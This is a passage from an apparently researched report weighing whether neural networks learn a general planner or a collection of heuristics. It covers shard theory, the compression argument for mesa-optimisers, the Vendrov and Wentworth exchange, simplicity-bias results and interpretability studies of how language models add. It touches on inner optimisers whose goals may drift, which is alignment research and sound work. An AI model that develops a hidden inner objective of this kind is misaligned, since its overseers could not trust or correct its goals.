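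The same design has obvious weaknesses. Stopped wheels served as a sign that a can was in front of the robot, so the arm would presumably have begun its search if the wheels had stopped for another reason. The language model that collected useless keys in a maze made a similar mistake. Herbert also could not work out that it should open a cupboard to reach a can inside. It kept moving towards an outcome across the variations its designers had provided for, which is a limited kind of agent-like behaviour.

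Another of the robots, Toto, could build a map and find its way to a chosen place, which makes it harder to dismiss as a bundle of reflexes. Whenever Toto recognised a new landmark, such as a wall or a corridor, an unused behaviour in its network came to represent that place and formed links with the behaviours for neighbouring places. When a person chose a destination, activation spread from it through these links, and Toto used this activation to decide where to go next. In this report's terms, Toto had a world model, but it is debatable whether it had search, because it never assembled a complete route or compared whole routes with each other. One could also call spreading activation through a map a small general algorithm for navigation, since it works for any destination on the map.

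Brooks inferred from the history of life that reasoning, language and expert knowledge are all rather simple once a creature can sense and move about in a changing world. Single-celled life appeared roughly 3.5 billion years ago and mammals 250 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. He considered the opposite interpretation, that symbols were the decisive invention and made progress fast, and replied that mobile robots built around symbols performed worse than his own. That was a reasonable point about the robots of 1990, but the dates fit either interpretation, including a version in which a general algorithm appeared late and sped up everything after it.

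Brooks acknowledged that nobody knew how to make more than about a dozen behaviours work together productively, or how to automate building new ones. He wrote that both his approach and the classical one had only "vague hopes" of generalising. Training addresses part of this problem, because gradient descent can adjust a very large number of small circuits together without anyone designing them. However, Brooks's engineers built their behaviours by hand, and he noted that the work had nothing to do with neural networks. His robots show that agent-like behaviour doesn't need a central planner, at least for simple tasks, but they don't show what a trained network will contain.

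Like Brooks, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, explained intelligence by the interaction of simple parts. In *The Society of Mind*, he described the mind as a hierarchy in which these parts combine into more capable ones. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer says people have an "adaptive toolbox" of simple decision rules, from which they select one that suits the situation.

### Momentum or fitness?

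Whether all intelligence works this way is a much harder question. Richard Ngo approached it by asking what sort of concept intelligence is. Physicists can describe momentum with a precise equation and prove things about it. Evolutionary fitness is just as central to biology, but no biologist can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits, because fitness depends on practically everything about the organism and its environment. Ngo calls the mindset in which intelligence seems more like momentum than fitness *realism about rationality*.

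A realist in this sense tends to expect a simple and powerful theory of intelligence and an ideal theory of how to make decisions. Ngo did not count AIXI as such a theory, for the same reason that he would not call physics a simple and powerful description of biology. A friend of his compared tolerating contradictions in one's moral views to accepting as an axiom that 51 is prime, but Ngo thought moral preferences were more like tastes in food. He suspected that even a much smarter agent could be "weirdly modular", as people are, so that describing it as having beliefs would leave out a great deal.

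His main evidence is that every intelligence we know of is messy, including humans, animals and neural networks. He acknowledges that human intelligence works in many domains it did not evolve for, which favours realism. But an animal can also be fit in a new environment, and this doesn't make fitness any easier to write as an equation.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, replied that Ngo had compared intelligence with the wrong thing. She argued that no simple equation describes a particular species because each species is a rather arbitrary point in the space of possible organisms, but that an abstract theory of evolution is still possible. Ngo answered that such a theory would be of little use. It could predict that species adapt faster if they reproduce sexually, but it couldn't explain how to build a better bird. The corresponding theory of intelligence might predict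 that agents with more computing power do better in new environments, which would hardly help anyone make them safe.

Kosoy disagreed strongly, arguing that improving a bird means modifying an existing, messy system. Engineers who make something from scratch, such as a car, rely heavily on theories of mechanics and thermodynamics, and they need theory just as much for a spacecraft, which is more complex. Her best example is cryptography. Cryptographers have reduced the security of many different protocols to a small number of conjectures, some with a great deal of supporting evidence, even though in the 1960s one could easily have said that codes were too messy for theory to be much use in designing them.

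The cryptography example is a good reason not to give up on theory. Its implications for the systems that companies now train are less clear, because engineers choose the training algorithm and the data but do not design the resulting circuits. In this respect, a trained network is more like Ngo's bird than Kosoy's car. Kosoy could reply that this is why engineers should build AI differently, but that does not describe the systems they build now.

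Ngo later restated the disagreement, partly in response to Abram Demski. He distinguished between how intelligence functions and what it is. People can learn a lot about electricity from the relations between voltage, current and resistance before they know that it is a flow of electrons. Ngo accepted that intelligence might likewise have a nature worth discovering, but he doubted that its limit, "perfect rationality", was any better defined than perfect fitness. He concluded that the two sides disagree about how much we can learn from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence about the AI systems we are worried about.

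Demski did not think this was the main disagreement either. He said his own view was closer to the comparison with fitness, and that biologists still had every reason to want a theory of evolution. Another participant suggested that precision is what matters. A programmer can add two numbers without thinking about the computer's circuits because addition works reliably at every level above them. A theory of rationality could support engineering in this way only if its predictions were about as reliable, and he guessed they would not be.

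If Ngo is right, there may be no ideal design for capable systems to converge on, which weakens one reason to expect a single general algorithm. But his argument is about theories of intelligence and doesn't settle what mechanism an intelligent system uses. A system could approximate a well-defined ideal with thousands of rough rules, and a short learning algorithm could fill a network with content that nobody can summarise.

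### Is general intelligence one thing?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that general intelligence is not a unified capacity. Like Legg and Hutter, they treat general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments. But they argue that combining a system's performance across all possible goals and environments into one score requires arbitrary choices. Two equally reasonable scoring models might give the same system very different scores.

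Their examples make it hard to treat human abilities as the natural standard. People cannot detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and almost all human plans would fail in the deep sea. Seeing shapes in a cluttered room takes extremely complex processing, but it is not clear that this ability belongs in the same category as solving verbal puzzles. Leaving it out would exclude a large part of human cognition, while including it would require deciding how much it should count.

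Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human-like patterns of ability "familiar intelligence". They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make, such as an image classifier mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle. They disagree with critics who take such errors as proof that these systems understand nothing, citing research by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers respond consistently to features of images that people cannot see. Optical illusions fool people too, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test is poor evidence that a system can do much else.

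This conflicts with Ruthenis's claim that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. Legg and Hutter could reply that giving simpler environments more weight is a principled choice. But an environment's simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe it, so the weighting is still somewhat arbitrary.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel are writing about abilities, and either kind of mechanism can produce uneven abilities. A patchwork of heuristics would be good at some tasks and bad at others, but so would a single general learner trained on millions of books with no experience of handling objects. Their argument works best as a warning against inferring a single underlying algorithm just because we have a single word for what it produces.

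### Shard theory

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory to explain how a learning system comes to have values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary of their work from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, defines shards as influences on decisions that form through reinforcement and become active in particular contexts. For example, if a person finds a friend's smile rewarding, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet the friend or to tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a "friendship shard", which affects decisions when friendship seems relevant.

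Turner and Pope's most detailed example is a baby who likes juice. The baby begins with something like a reflex to grab and drink any juice in front of it. Later it has a crude model of the room, which includes juice out of sight behind it. When it happens to turn round and see the juice, the reflex makes it grab and drink. The reward strengthens the turn as well as the grab, so the baby learns to turn round when it believes there is juice behind it. In this way, the baby's rules gradually come to depend on what it believes rather than on what it sees.

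Other rewards build other shards, such as one for the company of friendly adults. A baby that turned towards the juice, then towards an adult, then back to the juice would waste effort, so learning tends to discourage this. The baby acquires a crude planner, which has to choose one course of action. Turner and Pope describe the shards as bidding for plans. The juice shard makes the baby more likely to choose plans that its world model predicts will lead to juice, because this influence led to reward in the past.

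Most shards don't plan, and Turner and Pope estimate that they are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is. The juice shard, for example, won't make the planner take account of juice in the room unless the baby has learned to do this. But a large network could contain more capable shards. According to the AI Alignment Forum's entry on *shard theory*, some could be sophisticated enough for us to model them as negotiating with one another. This might explain why people act against their own better judgement, or change their values after moral reflection.

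The theory suggests that training an artificial network will build many loosely connected circuits, each of which produces some behaviour that earned reward. A circuit activates when the situation resembles those in which it was useful. The introduction to a 2023 interview with Pope on AXRP contrasts a superhuman AI that ruthlessly optimises for one thing with "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

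Shard theory includes a planner, although people often treat it as the opposite of the one-algorithm view. In a discussion of the theory, one defender accepted that networks would carry out some kind of search and objected only to the assumption that the search would always serve the same objective. A network might generate its objectives from the situation it is in, just as it generates its plans. In that case, the two camps could agree about the search mechanism but still disagree about whether its goals stay fixed.

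Ngo has complained that shard theory is neither a theory nor even a hypothesis. In his opinion, it mostly restates what many machine learning researchers already assume, that neural networks are sets of heuristics. He would find it more useful if it explained how simple heuristics combine into larger parts that pursue goals more and more coherently. Another critic said that the theory begins with rules such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that have beliefs and negotiate. How the first could turn into the second was always the mystery about AI agents, and the theory seemed to him to reproduce that mystery inside the agent's head.

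Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap, but he didn't think shard theory only restated the usual assumption. To him, "a set of heuristics" suggests shallow statistical functions that work side by side, whereas shard theory concerns heuristics that interlock and build on each other until they amount to intelligence. He also decided that experiments were now more useful than further theory, and later reported evidence of several context-dependent influences in a network trained to solve mazes.

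In the juice example, reflexes develop first, then a world model, then planning, which is a more specific claim than that networks contain heuristics. But Ngo seems right that the theory doesn't predict how far this process will go. A system in which one shard eventually wins control of the planner fits the theory about as well as one in which dozens keep bargaining forever.

The evidence from human psychology is mixed. *Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) found that the theory's emphasis on context fits some kinds of learning well, such as conditioning, in which an animal learns to associate a situation with a reward. But the theory does not address top-down influences in the brain, which may make the learning of values less local. If a person's general ideas about what matters can reshape many particular desires at once, their values will be less of a patchwork than the juice example suggests.

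### Learning to plan from other people

Elias Schmied, who writes about AI and cognition, thinks that even shard theorists overestimate the role of a general planner. In an essay he drafted in 2023, he describes a common picture in which reflexes develop into heuristics and heuristics into a general planning algorithm. He believes the last step never happens in people. On his account, what we call planning is a collection of separate habits that people pick up from others.

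Schmied discusses Steven Byrnes's example of someone who orders a Swedish princess cake long before eating it. Byrnes treats this as a plan that the brain makes using its model of the world. Schmied objects that the reward arrives about a week after the order, and it is hard to see how the brain could work out which of the week's many actions led to it. He likes cake too, but it has never occurred to him to order one a week ahead. He suggests that the person simply learned from other people that food can be ordered in advance.

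Many students who choose a university are mainly doing what people of their age are supposed to do. Schmied thinks cultural evolution explains why such behaviour looks purposeful. People whose habits happened to serve long-term goals were more successful and gained status, so others copied them. After thousands of years of this, a person can act in a fairly goal-directed way by imitating others. The role of company founder, for instance, comes with useful habits, such as working hard and asking for help, and a story about pursuing a goal.

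One reader objected that people also learn alone, since someone locked in a room with a pack of cards and the rules of solitaire will get better at the game. Schmied agreed and said that this was his point. Solitaire gives quick feedback, and he thinks people cannot learn such things for themselves without it. He also accepts that the human capacity to learn new tasks is probably general, and limits his claim to the step from intelligence to long-term planning.

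Another reader gave a better counterexample, which was how he arranged his move to the United Kingdom. He chose a type of visa, worked out when he would need it given his other travel, and realised he would have to ask his supervisor about graduating on a particular day. He also estimated his chances by reading about earlier applications. Schmied replied that people become this sort of planner because they want to be diligent and clever, and that they remember facts about visas for the same social reason.

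This may well explain why the reader knew the facts and bothered to use them, but it doesn't explain how he put them together. Nobody had taught him that his travel dates implied a conversation with his supervisor, and he could not have learned it by trial and error. He seems to have had some ability to combine what he knew into a new sequence, even if other people taught him the habit of trying. The reader who raised the solitaire example suggested that agency has a core, but a smaller one than people usually think, consisting of general habits such as checking one's earlier reasoning. Children might learn these habits at school too, when teachers tell them to work step by step and look for mistakes.

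If Schmied is even partly right, we can't reliably infer how much general planning machinery people have from how much they plan. Language models learn from vast amounts of human text, so they could acquire many of the same habits in the same way.

### New problems

The most common objection to the heuristics view is that heuristics fail on new problems. A heuristic is kept because it works in the situations that produced it, and it may not work elsewhere. Chiappe and MacDonald made this objection to innate modules, and Herbert, the can-collecting robot, illustrates it well. Brooks thought his critics paid too much attention to obscure cases. He argued that trying to handle every unlikely puzzle makes robots more complex and less robust, and that designers should concentrate on the puzzles that arise naturally. That advice is sensible for a robot like Herbert, but less reassuring for an agent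 that does scientific research, where new problems arise all the time.

A better reply is that heuristics can be abstract and can be combined. "Turn left at the red door" is useful in one building, but "if you are stuck, work backwards from the goal" applies to both mazes and proofs. In one account of how networks might combine rules, each layer contains many small functions whose outputs feed functions in later layers, and the network succeeds on unfamiliar inputs when it can combine these functions in ways that never occurred in training. A system with 20 rules that applies five in a row has 3.2 million possible sequences, so it could respond to a new problem with a sequence it has never used before.

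But almost all of those sequences would be useless for any given problem, so something has to select a good one. If a further rule selects it by recognising the type of problem, the same objection applies, because that rule also has to work on new types. If the system predicts what several sequences would lead to and picks the best, it is doing search with a world model. If this works for a wide range of goals, the system has what Wentworth calls general-purpose search, whatever its parts look like.

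Under this reply, a collection of heuristics flexible enough to solve new problems still needs some fairly general way of combining them. Ruthenis accepts that a general planner is useless without a large stock of concepts and heuristics. The two positions therefore differ mostly on how much of a system's competence comes from the part that combines the rules. If that part is weak, the system should do very well where one of its rules fits, but its performance should fall as tasks require longer and less familiar combinations, even if it has mastered every step separately. Performance should fall much less in a system with a strong general planner.

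## Whether training favours a compact planner or a spread of heuristics

A planner and a large set of heuristics can earn the same score in training. When they do, which one a network learns depends on what other factors influence gradient descent. The best-known argument that training favours planners is the compression argument of Hubinger and colleagues.

### The compression argument

One argument for the planner is that training algorithms tend to favour simple policies among those that perform equally well, and a planner is a short description of a complicated policy. A chess policy specified move by move would have to list a response to every position. A program that looks ahead and picks the most promising move needs only the rules of the game, a search procedure and an objective, and it works out each response when needed. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it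 should produce the planner.

Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a network on a single maze. If the maze is long and complicated enough, a list of every turn takes more bits than a general procedure for solving mazes, so the network might learn to solve all mazes after seeing only one. They don't expect this for tasks like noughts and crosses, where simple rules are enough for perfect play and a planner has no advantage.

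John Wentworth has used the same reasoning against shard theory. He thought we could probably rule out a network made of shards, to the extent that it takes much longer to describe than a search process with a simple objective.

A related argument concerns how varied the training environment is. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Suppose training can supply P bits in total, and the environment contains N kinds of situation that each need a completely different policy. The finished network does x bits of optimisation of its own in whatever situation it meets, and training has to spend f(x) bits to give it this ability. Each situation then gets

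(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits altogether. Say P is 1,000, x is 10 and f(x) is 400. With 10 kinds of situation, a network of ready-made heuristics gets 100 bits for each, while a network that searches gets 60 + 10 = 70. With 1,000 kinds, the heuristics get 1 bit each and the searching network gets 10.6. Search does better whenever N is larger than f(x)/x, which is 40 in this case.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model that makes many questionable assumptions. The most doubtful assumption is probably that the situations have nothing in common. Real situations usually share a good deal, which is why heuristics work.

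### A robot on a grid

A compact planner and a set of heuristics can be compared numerically in a small example. A robot moves one cell at a time on a 10 by 10 grid. It can start in any of the 100 cells, and its goal can be any of the other 99, which makes 9,900 pairs of start and goal. A wall may or may not stand in each of 20 places, which makes 2^20 layouts, or just over a million. The robot knows the layout, and the walls never block every route to the goal.

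The crudest policy is a table of the right move for every position, goal and layout. It has about 10^10 entries. Each entry is one of four directions, which takes two bits, so the table fills about 2.6 gigabytes.

Breadth-first search does the same job with a short program. It marks the cells one move away from the robot, then the cells two moves away, and so on until it reaches the goal, then traces the route back. It always finds a shortest route, although it may have to visit all 100 cells. A programmer could write it in perhaps 250 characters, or 2,000 bits.

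The robot could also head for the goal and, if a wall is in the way, turn right and follow it until the way is clear. Suppose this heuristic takes 1,500 bits. The robot doesn't compare routes and has to remember very little, mainly how close it was to the goal when it met the wall.

The goal is now four cells east of the robot, with a long straight wall in between. The robot can get past the wall by going either two rows north or six rows south. The shortest route goes north and takes 8 moves. The wall-following robot turns right, goes south and takes 16.

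| Method | Program length | Work for the journey | Working memory | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | about 21 billion bits | 8 look-ups | almost none | 8 |
| Breadth-first search | about 2,000 bits | up to 400 checks | several hundred bits | 8 |
| Wall-following | about 1,500 bits | up to 64 checks | about 10 bits | 16 |

A check here means finding out whether the robot can enter a neighbouring cell, and each cell has at most four neighbours. The two shorter program lengths are guesses, but the comparison doesn't depend on their exact values.

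If only description length counts, wall-following comes first and the table comes last by a wide margin. If the robot must also take the shortest route, wall-following is ruled out, and breadth-first search has a description about 10 million times shorter than the table's. This illustrates the compression argument. If only running time counts, the table comes first and breadth-first search last. If memory is scarce, wall-following comes first again, because the robot would have to store the whole table.

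Leonid Levin, a computer scientist, proposed a measure that combines length and time. It adds the logarithm of a program's running time to the program's length:

Kt = length in bits + log₂(number of steps), for the program that makes this sum smallest.

Breadth-first search scores about 2,009 bits on this sum, wall-following about 1,506 and the table still about 21 billion. The ranking is the same as for length alone, because doubling the running time adds one bit and multiplying it by a million adds only 20.

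Taking the logarithm of running time makes sense when searching for a program by trying them all, because each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to try, and doubling the running time also doubles the work. But a neural network's designers usually fix how many steps it can take, so it cannot run a program that needs more.

The number of problems also matters. A single route of 18 moves takes 36 bits to write down, far fewer than any of these programs. Breadth-first search becomes the shorter description only after about 55 such routes, or one route of 1,000 moves. Training on a single maze would therefore favour search only if the maze were very large and training had a strong bias towards short descriptions.

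### Vendrov's objection

Hubinger and colleagues expected that penalising description length would favour mesa-optimisers, and that penalising running time would disfavour them because training could produce useful heuristics in advance. They also observed that developers use far more computation to train most models than to run them, which seemed to favour "a network of highly-tuned heuristics".

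Ivan Vendrov went much further in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022), arguing that description length is the wrong measure for modern networks because it ignores how much computation a program needs. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order, is probably the shortest sorting program, but it is too slow to be useful. Human programmers like short programs because their time costs more than the computer's, and if running time doesn't matter, the shortest exact solution to a problem is usually some kind of search. Vendrov thinks this has misled people about what gradient descent will find.

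Gradient descent adjusts a computation whose size is already fixed. Vendrov gives the example of a network limited to 50 steps in sequence, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. If such a network uses some of its computation to compare candidates, it has less left for a better policy. He doubts that gradient descent selects for short descriptions strongly enough to make up for this, if it selects for them at all.

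Vendrov's objection seems strong for exhaustive search in chess but weak for the robot. A network can extend a breadth-first search in every direction at once, so it could find the robot's 8-move route in roughly 8 steps, well within the limit of 50. The search on the grid takes little computation because many routes pass through the same cell, which the search has to visit only once. In chess, a typical position has around 30 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead by brute force means examining about 700 million sequences.

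Vendrov makes a similar exception himself. A randomised maze has few regularities for heuristics to exploit, so search needs little or no extra computation, and a preference for simplicity could be decisive. He also limits his argument to what Abram Demski calls selection, and accepts that training may well produce controllers.

His other exception is human evolution. DNA specifies the brain only indirectly, and this genomic bottleneck favours compact designs. Gradient descent sets every weight directly, so it has no such bottleneck, although future training methods might. If this is right, the fact that people plan is weaker evidence about neural networks than it first appears.

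### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth answered that critics of the compression argument pictured search too crudely, as a system producing complete plans and throwing away the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store instead finds a free hour in their calendar, chooses a shop near where they will be then, and leaves the exact route for later. Each step rules out an enormous number of plans without considering them individually.

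He argued that there are general methods for generating heuristics, the best understood of which is problem relaxation. This means ignoring most of the constraints on a problem, solving the easier version, and using the solution as a guide to the original. On the grid, the robot could ignore the walls. Its distance to the goal is then the number of rows plus the number of columns between them.

A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, can use this estimate to search first the cells with the lowest total of moves made so far and estimated moves remaining. On the robot's journey, if no other walls are standing, breadth-first search visits 60 cells before it reaches the goal, while A* needs to examine at most 23. The same method works for every start and goal, so the program needs much less searching without becoming much longer. Wentworth thinks many heuristics similarly depend on the environment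 but not much on the goal. For example, a busy person can start by looking for free time whether they are planning a shopping trip, a meeting or a holiday.

Wentworth's other argument is that search is recursive. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, one can look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento and then another from Sacramento to Seattle. Each part is itself a route-finding problem, which the same procedure can solve only if it accepts different starts and destinations. Breaking problems into parts is useful almost everywhere, so he expects training to favour general-purpose search, which can take a wide range of goals and return a plan for each.

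This is a good answer to the charge that search wastes computation, but it still assumes what Vendrov mainly doubted, that training favours a compact general mechanism over many specialised ones.

Vendrov and Wentworth also use "search" differently. Vendrov means evaluating candidates and returning the best, and he calls a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. By this standard, a person who considers a few dozen possibilities and otherwise relies on analogies isn't doing much search. Neither is Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves simultaneous equations directly by removing the unknowns one at a time. Wentworth cares whether a process can solve a broad class of problems, and comparing candidates is just one way to do that.

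A reader objected that Wentworth's definition seemed to include even lookup tables. Wentworth replied that the definition excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. The robot's table is hard to classify by that rule, because it covers every goal the robot could have but would be useless on a grid of 11 by 11 cells.

These definitions account for much of the dispute. Wentworth doesn't expect networks to run brute-force searches, and Vendrov agreed with a reader who suggested that networks might learn many heuristics along with a more efficient search that uses them. But Vendrov wouldn't call a network very search-like if it improved a nearly finished answer in five small steps. They still disagree about whether training tends to build one component that can serve many goals or separate machinery for each. The answer would affect whether engineers could make a network safer by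 giving its planner a different goal.

### What kind of simplicity?

Wentworth expects training to favour compact policies because a policy that needs fewer weights leaves more of them free to vary. A larger share of all possible weight settings then produces that policy, so gradient descent is more likely to find one of them. In the discussion of his essay, Vendrov suggested instead that large networks generalise because gradient descent finds functions with a low norm (roughly, small weights), and that these functions need not have short descriptions.

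In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied functions that turn seven binary inputs into one binary output. The seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 such functions. The researchers set the weights of a small network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The probability of getting a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose.

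They then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance on the test. The trained networks did much better when the correct function was simple. Networks that started with much larger random weights had a weaker bias towards simplicity and did worse on simple functions.

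An earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), cites evidence that gradient descent finds a given function about as often as randomly sampling weights that fit the data would. This supports the idea that gradient descent tends to find the functions produced by the largest share of possible weight settings.

However, Mingard and colleagues used a method related to file compression as a stand-in for description length, which no program can calculate. The method gives a low score to repetitive lists of outputs. The binary digits of pi would score high, although a short program can generate them. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes the more general criticism that every predictor can be seen as having a simplicity bias under some way of measuring descriptions. So saying that networks favour simplicity isn't very informative unless one also says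 which kind.

Another problem with applying this result to planners is that Mingard and colleagues measured the complexity of a network's behaviour, not of the mechanism behind it. The robot's table and breadth-first search are equally simple by this measure if they give the same moves. The bias can affect what a network does on problems it never saw in training, where a partly filled table and a search would give different answers. But to learn which mechanism produced a given set of answers, researchers have to look inside the network, as they have with networks that play chess and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

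Another kind of simplicity, low degree, can conflict with short description length. A function has low degree, roughly, if its output never depends on many inputs in combination. According to *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025), earlier research found that many types of network favour such functions. The rule "answer 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1" is very short, but it has the highest possible degree, so a network with a strong bias towards low degree could struggle to learn it.

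### Small weights, short programs and small circuits

The recent result that most supports the compression argument concerns the size of a network's weights. Engineers often use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) considers looped networks, which repeat the same layers for as long as a computation requires, and assumes that each weight has a fixed precision. He proves that the smallest weight norm that can produce a complex function is proportional to K / log₂ K, where K is the length of the shortest program for that function. Favouring small weights in these networks therefore amounts to favouring short programs, and Vendrov's contrast between the two largely disappears.

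Musat acknowledges that the theorem describes the best possible solution, not what training will find. He also studied very large looped networks with random weights and found no similar preference for short programs. Either almost none of the networks had small weights, or almost none produced any output. This counts against extending the argument about weight settings to looped networks, although Musat calls his results partial. His measure also ignores running time, so even a very slow search would count as simple.

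In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) reaches a different conclusion for networks with a fixed number of layers. He studies residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the output of the one before. He shows that, under certain conditions, a measure of their weights is related to the size of the smallest circuit that approximates a function, where size is the number of elementary logical operations. The relationship is loose, because minimising the measure guarantees only a circuit whose size is at most about the square of the smallest possible size.

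A circuit contains no loops, so a step that a program repeats 400 times has to appear 400 times in the circuit. Circuit size therefore grows with a program's running time as well as its length. Jacot notes that small circuits are a worse guide than short programs when a program's running time is much longer than its description, and brute-force search in chess is an extreme example. On the grid, search still needs a smaller circuit than the table, since a few hundred checks take far fewer operations than storing 10 billion entries. If training does favour small circuits, it should favour search where search takes few operations and heuristics where it takes many. This is close to Vendrov's position, including his exception for mazes.

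However, Vendrov's premise is weaker now that language models write out their reasoning. His limit of 50 steps applies to one pass through a network, and these models make another pass for each piece of text they add. Musat treats this as a form of looping and cites proofs that it allows a transformer to carry out any computation. Hubinger and colleagues had already written in 2019 that the ability to store and recall intermediate results would favour mesa-optimisation by giving a network more time. A model that searches in this way does some of its planning in text, where people may be able to read it.

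### How much data, and which path

The amount of training data also affects what a network learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as minimising the total number of bits needed to describe a rule and to correct its errors on the training data. The bits needed to describe a given rule are fixed, while those needed to correct its errors grow with the number of examples. With enough examples, a more complex rule that makes fewer errors therefore gives a lower total.

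Experiments tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, where the network had to judge whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5. It could use the digit's shape, which determined the answer, or its colour, which was an easier but less reliable clue. In some experiments, it could also memorise a set of watermarks, which was harder but predicted the answer very well in training. With little data, networks relied on colour, and with more data they switched to shape. When watermarks were available, networks eventually switched from shape to watermarks. The amounts of data at which the switches happened matched the theory closely, with a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually and the theory predicts a sudden change.

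For the robot, suppose the training examples are moves along shortest routes. The program for wall-following is 500 bits shorter than the one for breadth-first search, but if correcting its mistakes takes an average of 0.1 bits per example, search gives the shorter total description after 5,000 examples. This would lend some support to the compression argument if Marty and colleagues measured description length by writing out programs, but they estimate it from how much data a network needs before it predicts well. By that measure "simple" means "quickly learned", so whether search is simple depends on how easily gradient descent can learn it, which is the question in dispute.

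*Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025) provides a small piece of evidence about route-finding. The researchers trained two-layer transformers to predict shortest paths through networks of up to 10 points. The models learned a kind of map in which each connection's position reflected the structure of the whole network. From this map, the researchers devised an algorithm that finds approximately shortest paths by repeatedly taking the step that looks best on the map. The algorithm compares only the next steps, so it is barely search in Vendrov's terms. But it accepts any start and destination, so Wentworth could reasonably count it as a general method within this narrow domain.

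Training will produce a planner only if gradient descent can reach one, even if a planner would be the best solution by every measure. Hubinger and colleagues call this condition reachability. A search algorithm may not improve the score until a large part of it is in place, and training that works in small steps may never get that far. Half of a breadth-first search program, for example, does nothing useful. But a complete search is useful even if it looks only two or three moves ahead. It can get a robot round a short wall, and looking slightly further gets the robot round a slightly longer one. If gradient descent can extend a search like this, a network could acquire a planner gradually, starting from something hardly more than a heuristic.

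## What has been found inside trained networks

Some researchers examine the insides of trained networks to find out whether gradient descent produces planners or heuristics, because theory doesn't settle the question. They usually choose a task simple enough that they know in advance what an algorithm for it would look like.

Researchers can find out what information a network contains by *probing*. They record its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes an input, and train a small classifier called a probe to predict something from them, such as where a chess piece will go next. A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information, so researchers also change activations and measure the effect on the output. In *activation patching*, they run the network on two slightly different inputs and copy one component's activations from one run into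 the other. In *ablation*, they set a component's activations to zero or to their average. A component matters if changing it affects the output much more than changing others does. These methods can miss a mechanism that many components share, because the rest may make up for the loss of any one of them.

### How language models add

Children learn a short algorithm for addition that works for numbers of any length. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for something comparable in four language models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used patching to find the components that mattered for prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They concentrated on Llama3-8B, where these components accounted for 96% of the model's performance. A few attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, brought the numbers and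 the operator to the last position, where later layers produced the answer. About 200 neurons in each of those later layers, roughly 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough to produce it.

Most of these neurons behaved like simple rules. One fired on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and raised the score of every answer in that range. Others fired when the first number was even, or when it fell within a certain range. No single rule can produce the answer 158. But 226 − 68 satisfies several rules at once, and 158 gets the highest total score because each of them raises its score slightly. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the most important neurons into such types, and called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

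They then switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems that fitted the rule, and it generally fell less on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training they examined. Llama3-8B had more relevant neurons, on average, for the problems it got wrong than for those it got right, but the neurons promoted the correct answer less strongly on the problems it got wrong. The researchers had expected it to have too few rules for these problems.

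Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They tested every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right and Llama3.1-8B got 98%. In all three models, the activations for a number formed a kind of helix. One part increased steadily with the number, and the other parts went round in circles, returning to the start every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers.

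Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by turning these dials. Researchers first described this method, the Clock algorithm, in very small transformers trained to study grokking. To add 27 and 48 on the dial of 100, where each number is 3.6° from the next, the hand turns 97.2° and then another 172.8°, stopping at 270°, which is 75. Neighbouring numbers are close together on this dial, so a small error would give 74 or 76. But they are 36° apart on the dial of 10 and on opposite sides of the dial of 2, so these faster dials can correct the error. The steadily increasing part is also necessary, because 25 and 125 have the same position on every dial.

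To test this, they replaced the models' activations with the values their helix formula predicted. At some layers of GPT-J, a helix with 9 parameters preserved the answer better than a general-purpose statistical summary with 27. They also traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copied the two helices to the last position, layers 14 to 18 produced a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turned it into an answer. However, they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, which is the core of the algorithm if GPT-J uses just one for addition.

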